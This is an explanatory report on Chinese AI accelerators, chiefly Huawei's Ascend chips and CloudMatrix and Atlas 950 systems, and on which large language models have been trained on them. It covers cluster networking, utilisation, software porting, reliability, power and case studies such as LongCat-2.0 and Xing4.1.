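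It is also hard to know how much of the growth US policy caused. China set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing turned most of the supply away, so lifting the US restrictions would probably not have given Nvidia its old market back. Supporters of Huang's view can reply that unpredictable US policy made Beijing this cautious. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, similarly concludes from Huang's brief departure that China cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the H200 episode.

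In the present shortage, selling H200s to China would take few customers away from Huawei. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Huawei would probably still sell every Ascend it could make, and Chinese developers would have more computing power. This weakens the case for exports as a way to hold back Chinese chipmakers. The case would be stronger if CXMT and SMIC expanded enough to end the shortage, because an imported Nvidia chip would then be more likely to replace a domestic one. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output will still be a small fraction of Nvidia's in 2028, so the shortage will probably last several more years.

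## How are thousands of weaker chips made to train one model?

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together and rewriting software so that the chips spend less time waiting for data. Its best-documented training run used about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent of their peak speed. Before Huawei's engineers optimised the software, a run on about 4,000 chips reached 18.9 per cent. Both figures are Huawei's own measurements, from *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by its Pangu model team.

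### Splitting a training run

A single H800 would have needed 318 years to train DeepSeek's V3, and it couldn't have held the model in memory. During training, chips have to store each parameter along with its gradient (which tells them how to adjust it) and running averages of earlier gradients, which commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, needs about 11.5 terabytes, the entire memory of 180 Ascend 910Bs.

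The simplest way to divide the work is by data. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, train it on different text, and average their gradients at the end of every step. When a copy doesn't fit on one chip, developers also divide the model. They can give each chip a few layers and have it pass its output to the chip with the next layers. They can also divide a single layer among several chips, which have to combine partial results before the next operation can start. Long texts can be split among chips too. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its "experts" for each token, so developers can put the experts on different chips and send each token to the ones it needs.

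These splits put very different loads on the network. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, a Huawei paper on network design, analysed the traffic for one of the company's own models:

| Split | What the chips send | Size of one transfer | Transfers | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a layer | partial results | 360 MB | 4,992 | 52.9% |
| By stretch of text | results for other parts of the text | 180 or 360 MB | 6,656 | 44.1% |
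| By expert | tokens and the experts' outputs | 10.5 MB | 4,992 | 1.5% |
| By data | gradients | 712 MB | 64 | 1.3% |
| By layer | output of a group of layers | 192 MB | 26 | 0.1% |

The first two splits produce 97 per cent of the traffic, so developers keep them among neighbouring chips with very fast links. The splits by data and by layer can use a slower network. Traffic between experts depends more on the model. Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 experts in each expert layer and uses eight for each token. Its developers found that communication between chips was one of their main bottlenecks.

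In that run, eight chips shared each layer, and 16 such groups held successive parts of the model. One copy of everything except the experts therefore took up 128 chips, and nearly 50 copies processed different data. The experts were spread across more chips, with each chip holding eight experts from each of its layers.

Splitting by layer leaves chips idle at the start of each step, when later layers have nothing to process yet, and again at the end. If there are p groups of layers in sequence, the developer cuts each step's data into m small batches, and each chip holds v separate blocks of layers, then the idle share is about:

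(p − 1) / (v × m + p − 1)

Huawei reports that chips were idle 19 per cent of the time with one block per chip and 10.5 per cent with two. The formula gives the same figures for 16 groups and 64 small batches (15/79 and 15/143). Using more blocks per chip reduces idle time, but the chips have to pass results along more often.

### Number of chips, peak speed and utilisation

Three numbers determine how much useful arithmetic a cluster does:

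effective performance = number of chips × peak performance × utilisation

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists peak FP16 rates of 230 petaflops for the Huawei system and 162 for the Nvidia rack, while Huawei puts its own system at up to 300. The extra chips more than make up for each chip's lower peak rate, giving CloudMatrix 1.4 to 1.9 times the rack's total. If Nvidia's rack reached 40 per cent utilisation, Huawei's system would need 22 to 28 per cent to match its throughput.

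The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for a recent run on Nvidia's B300s, but that figure and Huawei's 30 per cent probably don't count the same work. The report counts six operations per active parameter for each token. By that method, Huawei's run, which processed 1.46 million tokens a second with 39 billion active parameters, reached about 57 teraflops per chip. That would be 15 per cent of a 910B's peak if a 910B has half the peak of a 910C.

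Huawei may have used a slower version of the 910B, or included attention, the operation that relates each token to others in the text, in its count. Beam's count omits attention, which would have added only about 2 per cent. In two much smaller models analysed in *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention makes up 19 and 27 per cent of the arithmetic, so omitting it can change the count substantially.

Tokens per second give a fairer comparison when two models have about the same number of active parameters. Huawei's run processed about 243 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens at about 1,470 tokens per second per H800. Each H800 was therefore about six times as fast as a 910B, although its peak FP16 speed is only about two and a half times as high. DeepSeek gained some of that speed by doing much of its arithmetic in FP8, which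 the 910B doesn't support. At the efficiency it reported, Huawei would have needed more than 12,000 chips to match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s.

The gap is smaller in inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,943 tokens per second per 910C when generating answers with DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with the 1,850 per H800 that DeepSeek reported. The researchers work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, a company that rents out access to models, and the two tests didn't use identical workloads. But the result fits the chips' specifications, since memory bandwidth usually limits inference and the 910C has nearly as much as an H800.

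### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's rack

CloudMatrix 384 gives every chip full bandwidth to every other chip. It has 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, in 12 racks. Another four racks hold only switches. Each server has seven switch chips, each connected to 16 larger switches in the switch racks. Every larger switch has 48 ports, one for each server. The links leaving a server can carry as much data as the links inside it, so all the chips can send at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within one.

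Nvidia's rack works on the same principle with fewer, faster links. *SURMA* (2026) describes each of its 72 chips as having a 50-gigabyte-per-second link to each of 18 switch chips. A chip can therefore send 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 in CloudMatrix. Outside the rack, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes per second, according to Epoch AI.

Splitting a layer among eight chips works well in both CloudMatrix and Nvidia's 72-chip rack. CloudMatrix has more of an advantage when developers spread experts across many chips. Zuo and colleagues ran R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies, an arrangement that would not fit in Nvidia's rack.

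### The 8,192-chip Atlas 950

The Atlas 950 connects 21 times as many chips as CloudMatrix. Huawei can't give all of them full bandwidth to one another because that would take too many switches and optical modules, the parts that convert electrical signals to light. So it builds the network in levels, with the fastest connections between neighbours.

In the design by Liao and colleagues, each rack has eight boards with eight chips each. A chip has direct links to the other seven on its board and to one on each of the other seven boards, so it needs 14 connections instead of the 63 it would take to link it directly to every other chip in the rack. Sixteen racks in a four-by-four grid make a pod of 1,024 chips, and each rack has direct links to the others in its row and column. A further layer of switches joins eight pods.

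Distant chips have to share links because most of each chip's capacity goes to its neighbours. Each chip has 72 data lanes, and 16 of them lead out of the rack. Twelve of those 16 connect directly to the six neighbouring racks, which appears to leave four for other pods. If the Atlas 950 keeps these proportions, a chip that can send 1 terabyte per second in total can send about 220 gigabytes per second out of its rack and about 56 out of its pod. The first figure is about twice what an Nvidia chip can send between racks, and the second is about half.

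Huawei advertises the total rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Epoch AI points out that Huawei has not published the speed between pairs of chips in different parts of the system, or the bisection bandwidth, the total rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Without these figures, it is hard to say how well the Atlas 950 would handle a model whose experts are spread over several pods.

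Simulations by Liao and colleagues suggest that the design would slow ordinary training only slightly. With 8,192 chips and several large models, the design of the racks reduced training speed by 4 to 7 per cent compared with a network of switches that gave every chip full bandwidth. The direct links between racks reduced it by less than 1 per cent. The design also needed 98 per cent fewer large switches, which cut the network's share of the system's cost from 67 to 20 per cent. These results are plausible given how much traffic stays between neighbours, but they come from Huawei's own simulator, which it calibrated on prototype hardware, and they assume that software distributes the work well across the chips.

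Xu said in 2025 that Huawei's Atlas 950 would train 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, at 4.91 million tokens a second. It has 21 times as many chips, so each would do about a fifth less work than before. Xu also said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of a coming Nvidia rack. However, it fills 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres, and by Huawei's own figures, seven of those Nvidia racks could match its peak computing power.

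The systems that have appeared so far seem smaller. The version Huawei planned to exhibit in October 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets, according to *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). This version is a single pod, so it wouldn't test the connections between pods. Huawei Cloud planned to open its Ascend 950 cluster service in China on 30 September and abroad two months later, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

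ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster of 950DTs began operating in November and cost 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, the whole budget would buy only 7,500 chips.

Huawei has also reduced the size of its next-generation system. In 2025 it planned to connect 15,488 Ascend 960 chips, but the system it presented in September 2026 has 4,096, according to TechNode. This may be only the first version, and a smaller system would also be easier to build and keep running.

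Other Chinese firms build smaller systems of this kind. Alibaba introduced a server cabinet for 128 accelerators in 2025, and Baidu announced systems with 256 and 512 Kunlunxin chips for 2026. Kunlunxin also has 10,000-chip clusters, but their total size doesn't show how many chips share the fastest links. Cambricon's results probably depend a good deal on the networks that large customers such as ByteDance build around its chips.

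### CANN and the cost of moving from CUDA

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and rarely program a chip directly. PyTorch calls kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. These kernels use CUDA on Nvidia chips and CANN on Huawei's Ascend chips. CANN includes a driver, a runtime that schedules work, libraries of ready-made kernels, and a compiler that combines operations. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, designed around Ascend chips, but the company trained Pangu Ultra MoE with a version of Megatron, an open-source training framework that Nvidia created for PyTorch.

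Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing work to Ascend as "almost friction-free". This may be true for a standard model that uses only operations in Huawei's libraries, but it is much less true for leading developers, who write their own kernels to get more speed out of the hardware.

A CUDA kernel describes what one of thousands of similar threads should do. Earlier Ascend chips have separate units for matrix arithmetic and for simpler operations, as *HyperOffload* (2026) describes. The programmer has to cut the data into blocks, move them through small buffers on the chip, and keep both kinds of unit busy, so a fast CUDA kernel often has to be redesigned for these chips. The 950's support for CUDA's style of execution should help. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* mentions that CANN also supports Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run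 on different chips, and this should help too.

The chip can also influence the design of the model. The matrix units in Ascend chips multiply 16-by-16 blocks of numbers, so Huawei's engineers chose dimensions for Pangu Ultra MoE that divide evenly into such blocks. They compared about 10,000 designs in a simulator before choosing one. A developer moving a finished model from Nvidia's chips can't change its dimensions this way without retraining it.

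Communication software needs similar work. Older libraries are designed for fast links inside a server and slow ones between servers, which isn't how CloudMatrix works. *StrataCL* (2026) presents a new communication library for that system, and *UBEP* (2026) redesigns the exchange of tokens between experts. Both papers appeared in July 2026, more than a year after Huawei launched the hardware, so early customers probably didn't get its full performance.

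Huawei's work on Pangu Ultra MoE raised utilisation by 59 per cent in four steps. Better use of memory raised it by 16 per cent over the starting point. Having the chips communicate while they calculated added another 11 per cent. The next 16 per cent came mostly from reducing delays in the ordinary processors, which had been sending instructions too slowly to keep the accelerators busy. Merging small kernels into larger ones added 6 per cent. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35 per cent gain from applying many of the same methods to a smaller model.

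On 6,000 chips, a 59 per cent gain in utilisation is equivalent to adding about 3,500 chips at the old utilisation. At $10,000 each, those chips would cost $35 million, enough to pay a large team of engineers. For a start-up with 200 chips, the same work would add the equivalent of only $1.2 million in chips. Porting is therefore much easier to justify for Huawei or ByteDance than for a small developer.

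The engineers' time is hard to estimate in general. Zuo and colleagues' paper, which is mostly about serving one family of models on one system, has 46 authors, though the number of authors is a crude measure of labour. AI may reduce the time needed considerably. *ForgeTrain* used AI to write training software for both Nvidia's H100 and Ascend chips, although the Ascend versions trained models of only 130 million and 1 billion parameters.

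Number formats create more work. The 910C has no FP8 arithmetic, so Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to INT8, which uses evenly spaced whole numbers. The converted model's accuracy was close to the original's on 16 benchmarks. Training in INT8 is harder because gradients vary enormously in size, and evenly spaced numbers represent very small and very large values badly. The 950 supports standard FP8 and Huawei's own eight-bit format, HiF8. Xu said HiF8 is nearly as precise as FP16, but developers who adopt it will have to retest their training methods.

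### Failures and checkpoints

More chips also mean more failures. If one chip fails every five years on average, and failures are independent, a system with 8,192 chips has one every 5.3 hours:

5 × 8,760 hours / 8,192 ≈ 5.3 hours

About 1,820 of Nvidia's B300s have the same peak FP8 performance. At the same failure rate per chip, that system would have only one failure a day. Huawei would therefore face more than four times as many interruptions for the same computing power, unless its chips are more reliable.

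A single failure can stop the whole run because the other chips need the missing results. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and everything else needed to continue. After a failure, they replace the faulty chip, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Saving too often wastes time, but so does repeating hours of work. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

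interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the 8,192-chip system should save one about every 25 minutes. It would spend roughly 8 per cent of its time saving checkpoints and repeating work, compared with under 4 per cent for the 1,820 Nvidia chips. Restarting takes more time. In the Beam run on Nvidia chips, running slowly after restarts reduced average utilisation from 21 to 18 per cent, a loss of about a seventh.

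Liao and colleagues' design includes a spare chip in each rack to take over when one of the other 64 fails. They estimate that the network of an 8,000-chip system would fail every 98.5 hours with this design and every 13.8 hours with a conventional one. If repairs took 75 minutes, their network would be available 98.8 per cent of the time. That figure excludes chip failures. If a chip failed somewhere in the system every 5.3 hours and also took 75 minutes to replace, the whole system would run only about 80 per cent of the time. Cutting every repair to 13 minutes, which Huawei says its monitoring tools can do for network faults, would raise this to 96 per cent.

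The network estimate may not apply to the Atlas 950 as built. The estimate assumes a network that relies heavily on electrical cables, which fail less often than optical links, whereas Xu described optical connections between all the cabinets. Huawei says it has made these connections 100 times more reliable and that they can switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault.

### Power

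SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kilowatts and Nvidia's GB200 rack about 145. Huawei's system has at most 1.9 times the peak performance, so it uses at least twice as much electricity per operation if both reach the same utilisation. Older manufacturing processes and the optical modules that connect so many chips explain part of the difference.

Huawei is trying to reduce the second of these drawbacks. Its new Ascend 960 system replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 units that sit closer to the chips. According to TechNode, Huawei expects this to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, and to keep the system available 99.8 per cent of the time.

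Electricity is a small part of the cost of using these chips. CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the network's power. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one chip all year costs about $1,000, excluding cooling. When accelerators are scarce and cost many times that amount, Chinese buyers have good reason to accept the extra power use.

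## Which models have been trained on Chinese chips?

The largest model known to have been pre-trained on a cluster of Chinese chips is LongCat-2.0, which the food delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the chips were almost certainly Huawei Ascends. Huawei, China Telecom and the speech technology company iFlytek have also trained large language models on Ascends. ByteDance has pre-trained a series of models on Chinese chips but has not identified the chips. DeepSeek, by contrast, reportedly trained its flagship V4 on Nvidia hardware.

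News reports about models "trained on Chinese chips" often mix up pre-training, post-training and inference, which differ greatly in difficulty. An undetected error in pre-training can spoil weeks of work by thousands of chips. Post-training starts from an existing model, which may have been trained on Nvidia chips. A fault during inference affects only the requests that a small group of chips is handling.

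The table lists the stages that developers carried out on Chinese chips. A question mark means there is no confirmed figure.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (total / active) | Pre-training tokens | Chinese chips | Stage on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | Huawei | 718 billion / 39 billion | ? | about 6,000 Ascend 910Bs | pre-training and post-training |
| R2, 2025 | DeepSeek | ? | ? | Ascends, number unknown | failed attempt at training |
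| RoboBrain 2.5, January 2026 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 8 billion | ? | about 1,000 Moore Threads S5000s | "full process", stages unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, specialised version, June 2026 | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, Huawei and others | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | not applicable | at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | post-training only |
| LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion / 48 billion | over 35 trillion | about 50,000, probably Ascend 910Cs | pre-training, post-training and inference |
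| Ernie 5.1, by mid-2026 | Baidu | ? | ? | Kunlunxin chips, number unknown | training, stages unclear |
| Xing4.1-Preview, December 2026 | China Telecom | 285 billion / 17 billion | ? | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | pre-training, and reportedly the later stages |
| Seed-OSS, announced December 2026 | ByteDance | ? | ? | ? | pre-training |

### The first Ascend runs and DeepSeek's failure

iFlytek started early and needed a great deal of help. It began working with Huawei on training in 2023, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers were on the project at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The two companies built a cluster of 10,000 Ascends. iFlytek's Spark V3.5 then became the first model in the hundred-billion-parameter class to come from a domestic cluster. iFlytek has trained all its Spark models on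 Ascends and is now building a second cluster, of about 30,000 chips.

China Telecom, the state-owned carrier, trained one generation of its TeleChat models on 640 Nvidia A100s and the next on up to 8,000 Huawei Ascend chips, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE followed in May 2025. Huawei says the model performs comparably to DeepSeek's R1 and does particularly well on medical benchmarks. At the speed reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's training cluster would take about 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3, about twice as long as DeepSeek needed.

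Training a model on Ascends was easier for Huawei than it would be for a customer, because Huawei's engineers knew the hardware and chose the shape of the model to suit it. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascends after encouragement from Chinese officials. People familiar with the work described unstable chips, slow connections between them and software inferior to Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

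That account comes from unnamed sources, and it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the chips rather than from DeepSeek's unfamiliarity with them. DeepSeek also had to rewrite a lot of its own low-level code for Nvidia chips. iFlytek's experience suggests that a visiting team of engineers might not have been nearly enough.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In June 2026, Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in Shenzhen post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to a Shenzhen government post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). They started from the finished model that DeepSeek had released, and DeepSeek was not part of the group.

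V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, from the newsletter xyzlabs, gives the number of active parameters as 49 billion. The Shenzhen group adjusted all the parameters, whereas many post-training methods that need less compute change only a small number. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, this takes at least about 25.6 terabytes of memory, which is the full memory of 200 910Cs. The training was therefore demanding even though it used little data.

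The institute's technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes two training steps. The first used more text about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and the second used about 10,000 worked examples. The first step, called "continued pre-training", uses the same method as pre-training but starts from a model that already has its general abilities, so it doesn't show that the cluster could have trained V4-Pro from scratch. The workflow also leaves out reinforcement learning, which leading developers rely on heavily for coding and agents. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores.

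V4-Pro's average score on four operations research benchmarks rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent. The smaller V4-Flash gained more, rising from 60.54 to 71.81 per cent, slightly above the original V4-Pro. These gains mostly reflect good training data, which would probably have helped about as much on Nvidia chips.

Utilisation is the more informative result about the hardware. It rose from the 11.67 per cent the group got with publicly available training recipes to 34.22 per cent. A customer who used those recipes without further work would have needed almost three times as many chips to train at the same speed.

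### LongCat-2.0

Meituan went much further by training a model, LongCat-2.0, from scratch. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average. The number ranges from 33 billion for easy tokens to 56 billion for hard ones because some of the experts do no calculation. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens according to Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card, or more than 30 trillion according to the launch announcement, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*.

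The run took just over a month. Training never went so wrong that Meituan had to return to an earlier checkpoint, and the company cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent. Its engineers rewrote many kernels, including some "deterministic" ones, which always produce exactly the same output from the same input. That makes a faulty chip much easier to find, because its output differs from that of the other chips. Developers using Nvidia hardware can usually get such tools ready-made.

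#### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan calls its hardware "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for a particular kind of work) and names no supplier. But according to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), Meituan also said it had used HCCL, Huawei's library for carrying data between its Ascend chips, so the hardware is almost certainly Huawei's. 数智前线 also reports, from its own inquiries, that Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 Ascends and has been one of Huawei's largest internet customers for them.

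The exact Ascend chip is less certain. Outside observers infer that it was the 910C from the network speed and the 64 gigabytes of memory on each die, as xyzlabs explains. The older 910B also has 64 gigabytes, so the memory alone doesn't distinguish the two. The word "superpod" is better evidence for the 910C, because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 superpod uses that chip. Of the newer chips, the 950DT came too late for this run, and Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill rather than training. The 910C is therefore the most likely chip, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it.

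#### How much computing the run took

A standard approximation gives the arithmetic needed to pre-train a model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all. The formula leaves out attention, so it is somewhat low for models that train on long texts. For LongCat-2.0 it gives:

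6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times the figure for DeepSeek's V3. It is by far the largest of the Chinese-chip runs that have enough published detail for the calculation.

Meituan's figures for training time and data are consistent. It reported a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At 1 trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days. Running 50,000 chips for 35 days amounts to 1.75 million accelerator-days, roughly in line with the "millions" on the model card.

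The efficiency figures are less consistent. One trillion tokens a day requires about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, while 50,000 Ascend 910Cs with an assumed peak of 0.75 petaflops each could perform 3.75 × 10¹⁹. Utilisation would then be only about 9 per cent, but xyzlabs cites more than 30 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how chips are counted. A 910C contains two dies, and engineers often treat each as a separate device. If the cluster had 50,000 dies, it had only 25,000 910Cs, and utilisation would be about 18 per cent. Counting the operations used for attention would raise it further. The xyzlabs figure may also describe a short test rather than the whole run.

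Meituan successfully completed the training run in about five weeks, even though utilisation was 9 per cent. The low utilisation made the run more expensive and tied up scarce chips.

#### How good the model is

Meituan reports that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of solving problems in real software projects, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and almost ten points below Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 88.9, behind all five American models in the comparison. Meituan took most of the competing scores on these two tests from other companies' reports, so small differences may only reflect different test conditions.

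The model card does not compare LongCat-2.0 with other Chinese models. In comments collected by xyzlabs, developers rated it slightly above GLM-5.1 and below GLM-5.2 for coding. Both GLM models are from the Chinese developer Z.ai. These comments are weak evidence, but like the benchmarks, they suggest that LongCat-2.0 is close to the leading models but not the best of them.

Meituan also says LongCat-2.0 is the first trillion-parameter model to complete training on domestic hardware. China Telecom may have a competing claim. Its TeleChat3-MoE series, described in a December 2025 report, used Ascend chips and included models with more than a trillion parameters, but it is less clear whether China Telecom fully trained the largest of them.

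### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom's next series is the best-documented case from a customer. *TeleChat to Xing4* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The work was done with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. According to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascends for three days in late November and released a model of the same size, Xing4.1-Preview, in early December. The livestream is decent evidence that a cluster of that size was running, though a status display can't show how well the model was learning.

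Chi and Xu, citing other media, say that every stage of training took place on Ascend chips. Hu and colleagues say this explicitly only of a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model in the series. For the large model, they specify the chips used in pre-training and describe the software for reinforcement learning, but not the hardware it ran on. They also give no token count, overall utilisation or benchmark scores, so the scale of the run and the quality of the resulting model are uncertain.

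An illustration with 15 trillion tokens, a little more than DeepSeek used for V3, gives a sense of the scale:

6 × 17 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip has a peak of 0.75 petaflops and utilisation is 30 per cent, the cluster performs:

8,192 × 0.75 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 830,000 seconds, or just under 10 days, so 8,192 Ascends could easily pre-train a model of this kind. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, pre-training would take a month.

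Measurements in *TeleChat to Xing4* suggest that some of the work went much more slowly. In a test with 1,024 processors and texts of 262,144 tokens, each training step covered 16 texts and took 24.5 seconds at best. That is about 167 tokens per second per processor, or 2 to 3 per cent of the assumed peak by the simple formula. At the same rate per chip, 8,192 chips would need about 127 days for 15 trillion tokens. Training probably took far less time than this, because developers normally do most pre-training on much shorter texts, which need less computation per token for attention. But 10 days is optimistic for a model that also has to learn to handle very long inputs.

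The same cluster would be far too small for the largest training runs. California's AI safety law starts to treat a model as a "frontier" model at 10²⁶ operations. At 30 per cent utilisation, the cluster would take about 630 days to perform that many, and a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs would take a little over 100 days. At the 9 per cent utilisation that LongCat's figures imply, the larger cluster would need almost a year. No published run on Chinese chips has come near 10²⁶ operations, and LongCat-2.0 used about a tenth of that.

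Larger clusters also bring problems that small tests don't reveal. Hu and colleagues reorganised the work of the ordinary processors that send instructions to the Ascend chips, which raised training speed by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 per cent on 8,192. China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter models in the same series, which will test whether its methods work for larger models.

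### Chips from other designers

Almost all the detailed evidence concerns Huawei's chips. The most important possible exception is Baidu, which switched on a cluster of about 34,000 Kunlunxin chips in April 2025. 数智前线 reports that Baidu trained Ernie 5.1 and other important versions of its model on Kunlunxin chips. If that includes pre-training, a second Chinese designer's chips have been used to pre-train a leading company's main model. The article doesn't separate the training stages or give the number of chips and tokens, so the evidence for Ernie 5.1 is much weaker than for LongCat-2.0.

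Moore Threads has had a small but well-defined success. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used about 1,000 Moore Threads S5000 chips to train RoboBrain 2.5, a model for controlling robots. The model was a sensible first project for a new chip because it has 8 billion parameters and needed far less data than a large language model. Moore Threads chips were also used in a training run for a model with 236 billion parameters, about 30 times as many. Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, though, that total is a poor guide to how much computation the chips did.

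ByteDance has pre-trained its open-source Seed-OSS language models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*. The announcement matters because ByteDance has some of China's strongest engineers and buys many chips. The announcement omits the chip supplier and the size of the run. ByteDance described the work as preparation for larger training runs on the next generation of Chinese chips, which suggests that this run was modest by the company's standards.

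Cambricon may have supplied the chips, since ByteDance is probably its largest customer. But a large internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told 数智前线 in mid-2026 that it used them for inference, not for training large models. Some developers of specialised industry models have reportedly trained on Cambricon chips. ByteDance could also have used Ascend chips, and no public evidence establishes which it used.

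T-Head's latest chip, the Zhenwu M890, is meant for both training and inference. Alibaba has deployed clusters of more than 10,000 earlier T-Head chips, but there is no well-documented case of a leading Qwen model trained on them.

### What the best Chinese models run on

*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) states that, as of mid-June 2026, no leading Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. LongCat-2.0 appeared less than two weeks later and is the strongest challenge to that statement so far. It matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro in total parameters and nearly matches it in active parameters.

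Shen reports that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained the V4 models on Nvidia chips with CUDA. It suggests that DeepSeek prioritized model quality and development speed, and had already invested heavily in Nvidia software. Meituan's priority was a supply of computing power that foreign governments couldn't cut off, and it could accept a slower start because its main business is food delivery.

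The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is indirect. *SLAI T-Rex* lists Kimi and GLM-5, along with DeepSeek's models, as examples of post-training work closely tied to Nvidia's CUDA or Google's TPU chips. Three months after that report, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the best Chinese models. Moonshot most likely trained it on Nvidia chips, because developers rarely replace their whole training system between two closely related models. This inference from earlier practice doesn't establish where the chips were or whether Moonshot owned them.

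Chinese chips do, however, now handle a good deal of inference. On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascends. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the first word of an answer typically appeared after 277 milliseconds and a single user then received 138 tokens per second. MiniMax has also put its latest model, M4, on Chinese chips. Such announcements show that a finished model runs well on the hardware, but they are not evidence of which chips the developer used to train it.

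DeepSeek's figures also suggest why a company might prefer not to train on its Ascend chips. One card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would earn back its price in about seven weeks of continuous use, before electricity and other costs. A company that also has Nvidia chips can keep those for training and serve customers on the Ascends.

### From demonstration to routine

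China Telecom is the best evidence that training on Ascends is becoming routine for some developers. It has trained several generations of models on clusters of about 8,000 Ascends, and has since used larger ones. iFlytek has a similarly long record. A company that had struggled through one run for publicity would have little reason to train its next three models the same way. However, iFlytek has been on a US export blacklist since 2019 and China Telecom is state-owned, so both had strong reasons to persist even if the chips were slow and hard to use.

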